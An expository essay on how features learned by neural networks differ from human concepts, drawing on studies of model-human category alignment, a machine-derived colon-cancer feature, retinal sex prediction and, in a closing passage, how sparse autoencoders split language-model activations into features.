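# How machine features and human concepts fail to match, and what this does to decisions made jointly

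## What machines and people each work with

In a joint decision, a person and a machine each contribute a judgement. For example, a radiologist reads a patient's chest scan and finds a small shadow in the left lung. A program has processed the same scan and gives a risk score of 0.23, meaning that about 23 in every 100 such shadows should turn out to be cancer. The radiologist can order a biopsy, call the patient back in three months, or leave the shadow alone.

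The radiologist's decision divides into five stages. The first is to describe the situation. The program holds the scan as a grid of brightness values, while the radiologist sees a nodule with ragged edges in a man who has smoked for thirty years. The second is to set the aim. The program's aim is whatever its designers trained it to predict, while the radiologist's includes sparing the patient a needless operation. The third is to state the uncertainty and decide how much a figure like 0.23 should count. In the fourth, she combines the two judgements into one choice. In the fifth, she gives reasons to the patient and perhaps later to a colleague or a court. The stages are only a way to organize the material. Working radiologists do not go through them in order, and many never put the aim into words.

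Something can be lost at every stage because machines and people work with different things. The program is a machine-learning system, which means its designers adjusted millions of numbers until its output fitted a large set of examples, rather than writing rules for recognising cancer. The representational gap is the mismatch between what such a system has learned, in both form and content, and the concepts, aims and stories that people reason with. A concept here is a category that a person can apply to new cases and use in reasoning, whether or not there is a word for it.

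### Activations, directions and features

Most current image and language systems are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units, and each unit holds one number. The list of numbers inside the network while it processes one input is called an activation. One layer of VGG-16, an image network psychologists often use, has 4,096 units, but three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three photographs produce the following invented activations in a tiny network.

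| Photograph | Activation | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | (3, 4, 0) | 5.0 |
| Aeroplane | (1, 5, 1) | 4.6 |
| Penguin | (3, 0, 4) | 1.8 |

Each activation is a point in three-dimensional space, just as three measurements locate a point in a room. A direction in that space is an arrow, also written as three numbers. Here the arrow is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The robin's distance along the arrow is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5.0.

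Suppose that later layers of the network respond whenever the sum exceeds 4. The direction is then a feature, a pattern the machine has learned to respond to. The pictures of the robin and the aeroplane activate it, and the picture of the penguin does not. A person labelling the feature with a word or short description might write "flying things", but "photographed against the sky" would fit the three pictures equally well, and the numbers are consistent with both. In a large network, even finding such directions requires a separate tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features.

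An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image, word or other item as a point in a space, where items the model treats alike lie close together. Directions in this space can also carry meaning. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues give an example from word2vec, an early program that learned word embeddings from text. The step from "car" to "cars" is roughly the same as the step from "apple" to "apples", so subtracting "car" from "cars" and adding the difference to "apple" gives a point near "apples". The review also notes that other researchers have found flaws in this kind of arithmetic, so the example is better taken as an illustration than as a general rule.

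### What people use instead

People see some members of a category as better examples than others. They agree faster that a robin is a bird than that a goose is one, and they show similar effects for "even number", although its definition doesn't allow for degrees. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch used such findings to develop a theory that a category has a typical member at its centre and fuzzy edges. The radiologist likewise knows what a typical tumour looks like, and a shadow may strike her as a poor example of one.

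People also reason with causes. Piantadosi and colleagues describe most people's everyday theory of how an aeroplane flies, which connects wings, air, pressure and engines and may be quite wrong. A radiologist who knows that the patient had pneumonia last winter may explain the shadow as a scar, and this explanation changes what she expects the next scan to show. People also have aims, which they state in words and only in part. "Don't miss a cancer" and "don't operate for nothing" are both sincere, but neither specifies how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

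Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, identified three things that make algorithms such as spam filters and credit scoring hard to understand. Companies and states keep some algorithms secret, and most people cannot read code. The third obstacle is that a learned model comes from mathematical optimisation in a very large number of dimensions, which does not fit the scale or style in which people interpret things. Publication would remove the secrecy and teaching would help with the code, but a radiologist with a computer science degree and access to all of a program's millions of parameters would still not know what the program had picked up in a scan.

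### More groupings than words

A simple count suggests that most of what a machine could learn has no name. Two yes/no properties, such as red and round, distinguish four kinds of thing. Each kind can be included in a group or left out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible groupings. English has no word for one of these, the grouping that contains whatever is red or round but not both.

Ten yes/no properties distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of thing and so allow 2¹⁰²⁴ groupings, a number with 309 digits. A language has tens of thousands of common words, so almost all of these groupings lack a word. Almost all lack a short description too, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows at most 10⁸⁰ phrases of twenty words. Giving every grouping its own description would take around 77 words each, even if every string of words meant something different.

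One reply is that training favours some features in this enormous set over others. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, name three pressures that narrow the choice. A network that must do many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that must do a single task. A larger network is more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also lean towards simple fits to their data, and larger ones do so more strongly. People tend to coin words for useful, simple patterns, so one would expect a fair share of learned features to have labels.

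The strength of that reply depends on what "simple" means. A faint regular texture across a whole image may take a network little computation to detect but a person a paragraph to describe, while "chair" is one word that nobody has a short formula for. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks. They allow that a system with a single narrow purpose may have efficient shortcuts with little connection to reality. The reply therefore applies least to very narrow systems, such as a program that only scores lung scans.

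Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ. They propose new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. Their experiments test the second kind, with one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied. They argue that a good new word is general enough to reuse and precise enough to tell the hearer something. The counting argument is another reason to choose the words carefully, because nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

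### Format and content

Two thermometers, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, differ in format, so anyone with the conversion rule can turn either reading into the other without losing information. A thermometer and a humidity gauge differ in content because they measure different things, and no rule will turn one reading into the other. People and neural networks also differ in content, though this can look like a difference in format because networks use numbers and people use words.

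Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, describe two years of work at Intel on an assistant for factory technicians. Objects on the workbench kept blocking the camera. When the engineers asked technicians to clear the view, the technicians often moved things the wrong way and sometimes blocked it further, because they couldn't tell what was in the camera's view. The team then marked the camera's field of view with a rectangle of tape on the bench, and the collection of usable data improved greatly. In this case, both the technicians and the system could work with the same information, which part of the bench mattered, and the tape was enough to convey it.

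Piantadosi and colleagues go further and argue that human concepts are probably vectors (ordered lists of numbers), because vectors can do each of the jobs that rival theories assign to concepts. Distance between vectors can represent how typical a member is, so the robin can lie closer to "bird" than the penguin does. Roger Shepard, the psychologist who pioneered this approach, placed colours in a space using only people's judgements of how alike pairs of colours were, and recovered the colour wheel. Mathematical operations can also bind each item in a relation to its role, so that in "the lightning caused the fire", lightning is represented as the cause and fire as the effect. Vectors can also represent concepts that people make up on the spot and have no single word for, such as things to save from a burning house.

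If this is right, numbers as such are not the obstacle. Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that vectors can in principle hold everything people use concepts for, because some very simple systems can imitate any computation. But if vectors can hold anything, we learn very little about what a particular brain or network contains from knowing that it uses them. Two people's concepts could both be vectors and still differ, and so could a radiologist's and a program's, so we have to measure whether the contents match.

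### How much the contents overlap

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with three classic psychological datasets, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They used a standard clustering procedure to sort each model's embeddings of the items into as many groups as people use, then scored the match with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 0.60 and matched or outscored models a hundred times larger.

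The match was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's ratings of how typical the item is. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. BERT reached 0.38, and most text-generating models stayed below 0.15. The layers that best sorted items into categories were worse at ranking the items within them.

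Shani and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that models compress more tightly than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the information needed to pick out an item to the spread of items around the centre of their group, and the machine's groups scored better than the human ones in every comparison. At least part of that advantage seems built into the method, since the clustering procedure chooses groups to keep the spread small, whereas the people who supplied the human categories had never seen the embeddings. The weak typicality correlations don't depend on that comparison, so they are the more reliable result.

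In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) gave an image network the odd-one-out task from psychology, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. They had 4.7 million such choices by people, covering 1,854 objects. The network, VGG-16, had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed the dot product between its activations for each pair among three pictures, took the pair with the highest result as the most alike, and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out. With the toy activations above, robin and aeroplane give 3 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 0 × 1 = 23, robin and penguin give 9, and penguin and aeroplane give 7, so the penguin is the odd one out, whereas most people would surely pick the aeroplane.

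Mahner and colleagues worked out the smallest set of dimensions that would predict the network's 20 million choices, and did the same for the human choices. A dimension is a scale on which every object has a value of zero or more, such as how food-like or how round it is. Predicting the human choices took 68 dimensions, and predicting the network's took 70. Two raters then sorted the dimensions without knowing which were human and which were the network's. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, which means they concerned what a thing is or is for, while many more of the network's concerned how a thing looks, or mixed the two. Four other networks had the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. Across all pairs of objects, human and machine similarities correlated at 0.55.

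Labels hid some of the difference. One network dimension seemed to mean "animal", and its highest-scoring pictures were animals, but it gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and wire mesh. Mahner and colleagues also found that in a sizable share of cases, people and the network picked the same odd one out using different dimensions. This matters for joint decisions because a radiologist who sees a program's answers match hers on case after case learns little about whether they would match for the same reasons on an unusual one.

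Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same task to two chatbot models. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text), received the photographs. The team derived 66 dimensions from each model's 4.7 million choices and compared them with 66 human ones. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4. By a looser standard, people and both models shared 38 dimensions. But the models leaned towards meaning while people made more use of appearance, the reverse of what Mahner and colleagues found for VGG-16. People had dimensions for red, black and tube-shaped that the models lacked. The models divided food and animals more finely than people did, with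 separate dimensions for frozen treats and for livestock.

The two results can both be right. People seem to fall somewhere between a network that learned from photographs alone and models that learned mostly from text. How closely a model matches people also depends on how it is measured. When Du and colleagues asked a further model, Qwen2-VL, to pick the odd one out, its similarities correlated with human ones at 0.70, but the correlation was 0.42 when they measured distances between its internal embeddings instead. The low typicality scores that Shani and colleagues found also come from embeddings, so they may not reflect everything the models can do. GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini are also old now, and the exact counts may not hold for their successors.

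Part of the gap between models and people comes from the models' training data. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used, such as how exciting a word is or how much one experiences the thing it names by smell or with the hands. For each model and scale, they tested whether the model's ratings differed more from a person's than another person's did. They found no sign of a larger difference in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales unrelated to the senses, 4 of 24 on sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on scales of bodily action. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on the visual scales.

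### Whether models are converging

A more hopeful view is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. Huh and colleagues claim that networks with different designs, trained on different data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which can be read as a version of this view. They call the endpoint "platonic", after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

Their argument starts from a world of events that leave traces in pictures, in sentences and in other records. Many networks learn by telling apart things that occur together from things that do not. Under idealised conditions, such a network ends up with embeddings f in which the dot product of two items a and b is

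f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a given b) / P(a) ] + constant.

The fraction is how often a turns up near b, divided by how often a turns up at all. If rain occurs in 10% of all moments and in 40% of the moments near an open umbrella, the fraction is 4. Rain and umbrellas occur together in the world, so they also occur together in photographs and in text, and a network trained on either should arrive at the same dot products. The proof requires each kind of record to preserve everything about the event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real records do not, and give as examples a total eclipse of the sun, which no caption conveys, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph conveys.

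Huh and colleagues tested the idea on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the picture's nearest neighbours according to a vision model and the caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted how many the two lists shared. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the best score was 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether that score indicates strong agreement.

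The share of neighbours that models have in common is at least well above chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that unrelated models would share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, where n is the number of items and k the number of neighbours counted. For the paper's own test, with 1,024 items and ten neighbours, that is about 0.01. Other common measures are misleading because wider networks score higher by chance alone. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, the correlation between the language model's ability and a popular measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45,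 while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. This suggests that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

Researchers still disagree on what this implies about a shared reality. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and the overall measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar geometry does not determine what a representation is about, and that some of the agreement may be accidental.

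Two models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Huh and colleagues' best evidence of a link to people comes from colour. The distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive, and so do distances computed from which colours occur together in photographs. But colour is a favourable case, because people's judgements of it fit neatly into a small space. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that image and text models agree at a coarse level almost as well as two models of the same kind do, but agree less well on the fine ordering of items within a class. Shani and colleagues found a similar pattern between language models and people, which share broad categories but agree little on what is typical within them. A radiologist is more likely to need help ranking one small shadow against another than telling a lung from a heart, and agreement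 is weakest on such fine comparisons.

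## Medical images: two patterns doctors had no name for

The first stage of a joint decision is to describe the situation, and people need words for that. In two medical cases, a network picked up a pattern in images that doctors had no word for, and researchers then tried to identify it and teach it to people. The pattern in slides of colon cancer now has a name, and pathologists can find it with an ordinary microscope. For the pattern in photographs of the back of the eye, researchers have only partial descriptions, and people who learn them still do much worse than the best networks.

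### A network trained on survival

After a surgeon removes a colon tumour, a pathologist examines thin stained slices of it and records how deep it has grown, whether it has reached the lymph nodes and how abnormal the cells look. The first two findings largely determine the patient's stage, which guides the decision about chemotherapy. But patients in the same stage can fare very differently. In stage II, only a small share benefit from chemotherapy, and doctors struggle to identify them.

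Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, built a system to predict which patients would die of the disease. They developed it on 3,652 stage II and III patients at the Medical University of Graz in Austria, then tested it on 1,239 other patients from the same years and 738 whom the hospital treated later. One network, trained on pathologists' outlines, located the tumour on each slide. A second network took small squares from that area, turned each into a list of numbers, averaged the lists and produced one risk score per patient. This second network was trained only on survival records, without labels for what the squares contained.

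Its training rewarded higher scores for patients who died sooner. For each death, the computer takes all the patients still under observation at that moment and calculates

e^(score of the patient who died) / sum of e^(score) for everyone still under observation,

where e is about 2.72. Suppose three patients remain, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the first one dies. The fraction is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 1) = 0.58, whereas three equal scores would have given 0.33. Training adjusts the network to make the product of these fractions as large as possible.

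The resulting scores predicted deaths from the cancer moderately well. A randomly chosen patient who died of it within five years had a higher score than one who didn't about 70% of the time in the first test group and 69% in the second. Statisticians call this measure the AUC (area under the curve) and write these results as 0.70 and 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect prediction would give 1. Among stage III patients in the first group, 76% of those with low-risk scores survived the cancer for five years, compared with 41% of those with high-risk scores.

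### How much of the score people can account for

To find out what the scores depended on, the team used R-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that other quantities account for. Suppose four tumours have risk scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Someone who knows nothing else about them does best to guess the average, 2.5, every time. The squared errors are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5. Now suppose the first two tumours are shallow and the other two are deep. Guessing 1.5 for the shallow ones and 3.5 for the deep ones leaves four squared errors of 0.25, which add up to 1. So for tumour depth,

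R² = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Wulczyn and colleagues first tried to explain the scores with nine standard clinical features, including age, sex, depth, lymph nodes and grade (how abnormal the cells look). These gave an R² of 0.18 in both test groups, leaving 82% of the variation unexplained. They used a version of R² that subtracts a little for each added feature, because any extra feature will fit some of the variation by chance.

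The team then made new features by sorting images of 100,000 squares of tumour, each about half a millimetre across, into clusters. They first passed the squares through a third network, which had learned from ordinary photographs to judge whether two images look alike, to produce an embedding for each square. They then clustered the embeddings with k-means, which starts with a fixed number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters settle. The team tried between 10 and 500 clusters and chose 200, because the best ten features from that set fitted the risk scores most closely.

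The team used the share of a patient's squares that fell into each group as a feature. One tumour might be 6% group 72 and 11% group 144. All 200 features gave an R² of 0.73 in the first test group and 0.80 in the second. Ten of them, which the team picked one at a time for the best fit, gave 0.57 and 0.61. The team fitted the weights separately in each test group. All ten features kept the same direction in both, but two were no longer statistically significant in the second.

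Pathologists need a description of a group of similar pictures before they can use it. Three pathologists (two, according to the paper's methods section) looked at sample squares from each of the ten groups without knowing the risk scores. In general, the high-risk groups showed small or solid clumps of abnormal cells, and the low-risk groups showed tumour that still formed glands and tubes, as healthy bowel lining does. These features are familiar to pathologists, but some of the descriptions are hard to tell apart. Two of them include intermediate-grade tumour, irregular tubes and mature scar-like tissue, and differ mainly in whether immune cells are present. With only these descriptions, a pathologist would probably struggle to sort new squares into the right group.

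The description of another group begins with "out of focus regions" and then mentions mostly low-grade tumour. Blur is a fault of the slide or the scan. The similarity network presumably grouped these squares because blur changes how a picture looks, while their low risk scores may come from the tumour in them. This could happen because the survival network played no part in the grouping. The 200 features are patterns that one network separates and that happen to correlate with another network's scores.

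### The tumour adipose feature

The squares in group 72 showed small clumps of moderately to highly abnormal tumour cells next to a lot of fat, so the team named this pattern the tumour adipose feature. When they ran the survival network on individual squares, those in group 72 scored 2.76 on average, while the next-highest group scored 0.97. Squares in which pathologists had marked cancer inside blood or lymph vessels, an established danger sign, averaged 1.03.

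Fat lies outside the muscular wall of the bowel, so the feature might just have been a sign that the tumour had grown deep. The team checked this by looking only at tumours in one depth category, T3, which have grown through the muscle, and the feature was still associated with worse survival.

To test whether people could recognise the pattern, two pathologists and three other researchers, all among the paper's authors, studied 50 example squares and practised on 50 more with feedback. They then judged 200 new squares, half of them from group 72. The pathologists agreed with the computer's grouping on 87.0% and 90.5% of the squares, and the other three on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%, so expertise in pathology evidently gave no advantage. Some of what they learned must have come from the examples, just as chess players can pick up an idea that has no word.

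The feature also predicted survival well without the network. A computer's measure of how much of a tumour belonged to group 72 had an AUC of 0.66 in the first test group and 0.68 in the second, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the full network. Guessing gives 0.5, so the feature kept about four fifths of the network's advantage over guessing in the first group and nearly all of it in the second. But the ten features together accounted for only about 60% of the variation in the network's scores, so this one must have accounted for less. The feature therefore captured most of what made the scores useful for predicting survival but left much of their variation unexplained, perhaps because some of the remaining variation has little to do with survival.

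This makes R² a limited measure of translation. It shows how closely a list of named features reproduces the machine's score, which matters to a pathologist who wants to know why a patient got that score. If she only wants to judge the patient's outlook, the AUC of the named features is more relevant.

### Pathologists at the microscope

A computer produced all of these counts. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether pathologists could assess the feature by eye. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years' experience, learned it from the published examples and a set of practice cases. They then examined glass slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and rated the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several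 places or widespread.

The two gave the same rating in 72% of cases. They agreed in 90% of cases on the simpler question of whether the feature was widespread, which is a kappa of 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For cancer in blood or lymph vessels, which pathologists have looked for in colon tumours for decades, kappas on standard slides have been only 0.23 to 0.28.

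After adjustment for stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). For deaths from the cancer itself the ratio was 2.29, though the whole study had only 36 such deaths. Patients with the feature in one or several places did about as well as those with none, with ratios of 0.91 and 1.00. A pathologist therefore has to judge how much of the pattern there is as well as spot it, and the earlier test on single squares did not cover that judgment.

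This is good evidence that people can adopt a machine's feature and use it without the machine. But it comes from only one hospital and two pathologists. Google, whose researchers had helped build the original network, also paid for part of the work. The study used old cases, so it can't show whether patients would do better if doctors used the feature to decide on chemotherapy.

### A similar marker that people found

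At about the same time, pathologists looking at slides noticed much the same thing without a network's help. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, from 2021, introduced a marker for places at the tumour's advancing edge where cancer cells touch fat cells. A tumour gland or a cluster of at least five tumour cells must lie against the fat, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. The paper reports that 25% of 449 colon tumours had such a place and that these patients died of the cancer sooner. Two pathologists agreed well on which tumours had one (kappas of 0.77 and 0.87).

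In 2024, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues compared the two markers in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. They examined 175 published squares that the computer had put in group 72. All 25 of the most typical squares met the SARIFA definition, but only about 60% of the others did, or 67% overall. None of 125 squares from outside the group met it. So the human marker covers only part of the machine's feature, including its most typical examples.

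The machine's group also included squares that failed the definition. In many of these, a strip of scar-like tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. In others, only mucus touched the fat, or there were immune cells or small nerve clusters that looked like cancer cells. Like the "animal" label in section 1, the name "tumour adipose feature" fits the best examples but obscures how varied the rest are.

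The difference could matter for patients. Reitsam and colleagues looked at 138 tumours from a public American collection, all without direct contact between cancer and fat. The machine's feature was present in 45, and those patients did not have significantly worse survival than the rest. This suggests that direct contact is the dangerous part and that the human definition is more precise. But patients with the feature showed a slight trend towards shorter survival, and 138 patients are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

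Reitsam and colleagues also proposed a biological explanation, in which tumours next to fat take up fatty acids and use them to grow. Two genes that help cells take in and transport fatty acids, CD36 and FABP4, were more active in tumours with the feature, and high activity of either tended to go with a worse outcome. Average activity was highest in tumours that touched fat, lower in those close to it, and lowest in the rest, although the differences from one group to the next were not statistically significant. Other studies suggest that the immune system is involved. *Distinct NK cell dynamics in SARIFA positive colorectal cancer patients* links the feature to unusual patterns in natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, and these patterns persist after the tumour has gone. None of this yet shows that contact with fat makes a tumour more dangerous, since an aggressive tumour may be more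 likely to reach the fat.

Later studies have applied the human marker more widely. *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* tested it on a much larger set of deep tumours and describes it as a strong predictor that adds to the established ones. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* also lists links to poor outcomes in stomach and pancreatic cancer, but found only one study of prostate cancer, with 301 patients. These results support the machine's feature to the extent that it overlaps with the human marker.

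### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A photograph of it shows the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, the blood vessels that branch out from the disc, and the fovea, a small pit that gives sharp central vision. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell men's retinas from women's with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors could not do this. They had no practical need to, since they can ask the patient, but the task is a convenient test case because researchers have the right answer for every picture.

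The first explanations were guesses by ophthalmologists, and Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list some of them in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. They trained their own network, which identified sex correctly in 82.9% of photographs, and used it to test several ideas. One was that the network detects a patchwork in women's retinas, which might arise because most women have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one off at random. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classified their eyes as male, but it classified 33 of 36 as female, and the team dropped the idea.

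They also slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how much the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the area around the fovea, at the centre of the macula, had one in about half. This led them to look at the angles at which blood vessels leave the disc. They built an online quiz that taught people to use one of these angles, and 210 people completed it. The average score was 54%, only slightly better than guessing, and the best players reached around 70%.

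A Japanese team led by Takehiro Yamashita instead measured features that eye doctors already knew, such as vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it, and combined them in a standard statistical formula to predict sex. The AUC in young adults was 0.78, according to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. Women's discs were more oval, for example, and one of their main arteries ran closer to the fovea. Each of these differences can be described in plain words, but together they predict sex much less well than the best network does.

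In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to generate hypotheses. After training it, they mapped the areas that most affected its answers. They also gradually altered photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or female. The altered "male" pictures gained thick, tube-like vessels and a sharper optic disc. The team used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences to test.

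The researchers tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine held up. When they tested those nine on another 400, five held up again. Men's retinas had more vessel branches, more branching points and greater total vessel length. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The second test mattered because differences found in small samples often look larger than they are. In the first test, men averaged 379 vessel branches and women 329, a gap slightly larger than the typical spread within each sex. In the second, the averages were 351 and 335, a gap of about a quarter of the spread. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone comparing one man's eye with one woman's could identify the man's by choosing the eye with more branches only about 58 times in 100.

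### Teaching people to see the difference

The team taught the five differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short illustrated presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback. In each trial, participants saw a man's retina and a woman's side by side and had to choose the man's. As with the colon feature, experience with such images gave no advantage. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the others' from 52.0% to 66.2%.

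Accuracy on pairs can be compared with the networks' AUC, because AUC is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. Two other studies show how much the networks' results varied with the data. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from UK Biobank, a large British research collection. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from a mixed population of hospital patients.

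| Who or what judged the photographs | AUC, or accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|
| Poplin's network, 2018 | 0.97 |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 0.93 |
| Network of Munk and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Hand-measured features, young adults | 0.78 |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues, two test sets | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 0.66 |
| Non-experts after training | 0.66 |
| Both groups before training | 0.52 |

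These networks are all several years old, so the figures show what that generation could do. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the accuracy of Korot's network fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from outside the original collection. The gap between people and the best network may therefore be somewhat smaller on a new clinic's patients than in the table.

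Delavari and colleagues report that their trained participants did about as well as their own network, which they had trained on only 3,306 photographs. They consider this consistent with people having learned everything the team had drawn from the network. But a person and a network can reach the same accuracy using different cues, so similar scores are not enough to show this. The study also had no group that did the practice pairs without the presentation, so some of the improvement may have come from the feedback rather than the named differences. Dieck and colleagues compared people and a network picture by picture, and found no significant relation between how reliably people classified a photograph and how confident the network was. The rule people learned in that study seems to have been a poor approximation of what the network did.

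### Whether a name explains the network

Wulczyn and colleagues showed that the network gives high scores to squares in group 72, the tumour adipose feature, and that tumours with many such squares get high scores overall. The squares have several things in common, including fat, small clumps of cells and often a lack of scar-like tissue, and we can't tell from the scores which of these the network responds to. A doctor who hears that a tumour got a high score "because of" the feature doesn't know this either, though she may reasonably think she knows how the network works. One way to find out would be to alter one of these things, for instance by replacing the fat in a picture with scar tissue, and see whether the score changes. Dieck and colleagues did a crude test of this kind when they moved grey squares across images of retinas. The test showed where the network's information was, but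 the team still had to guess what it was.

For colon cancer, researchers captured most of the network's predictive power in a feature pathologists can look for on a slide, but did not establish which part of the pattern the network used. For the retina, researchers probed the network more directly, but could put into words only a small part of what it could do. A pathologist judging a patient's outlook can use the colon feature whether or not it explains the network, since she can find it herself and check it against what she knows of the patient. She would need the explanation to judge whether to trust the network on an unusual tumour, where the fat might not indicate a worse outlook.

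A name can also suggest more than the measurements support. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) examined photographs of 1,653 healthy eyes from people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. A formula combined 42 measurements of each eye into a number between 0 and 1, originally the estimated probability that the eye was a woman's. They call this number the fundus sex index and treat it as a degree of femininity. Women averaged 0.64 and men 0.35, with a wide overlap.

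Women with high blood pressure had a higher index than other women (0.68 against 0.63), and so did women with diabetes (0.74 against 0.64), though only 27 women had diabetes. Men showed no significant difference for either condition. The team suggests that female hormones may be involved, but calls this hypothetical and did not measure hormones. When the team analysed sex, age, smoking and the two diseases together, only sex was significantly related to the index. The team nevertheless suggests that men who choose professions such as nursing may have more feminine retinas. The evidence for the index is that it separates men's eyes from women's fairly well, but a score near the middle may mean only that these 42 measurements are not enough to identify the person's sex.

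## The features inside a language model: how many can be labelled

Pathologists learned the tumour adipose feature from about a hundred example pictures. A large language model has many thousands of features, too many for people to study each one that closely. Yet safety staff at AI companies need descriptions of these features, because they now examine a new model's activations to help judge whether it is fit for release. They mostly use sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, and they leave most of the labelling to other language models.

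### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it has an activation for every token. A sparse autoencoder takes one such activation, x. Its encoder computes a list of feature values, f, and its decoder uses those values to build an approximate copy of the activation, x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

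W_enc and W_dec are grids of learned numbers, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is high for words that begin with "sta", and the second is high for words about states and governments. "Station" has the activation (1, 0) and "state" has (1, 1). Feature A takes its value from the first number and has the direction (1, 0), while feature B takes its value from the second and has the direction (0, 1). For "state", both features have the value 1, and the decoder computes 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1), which exactly matches the original activation.

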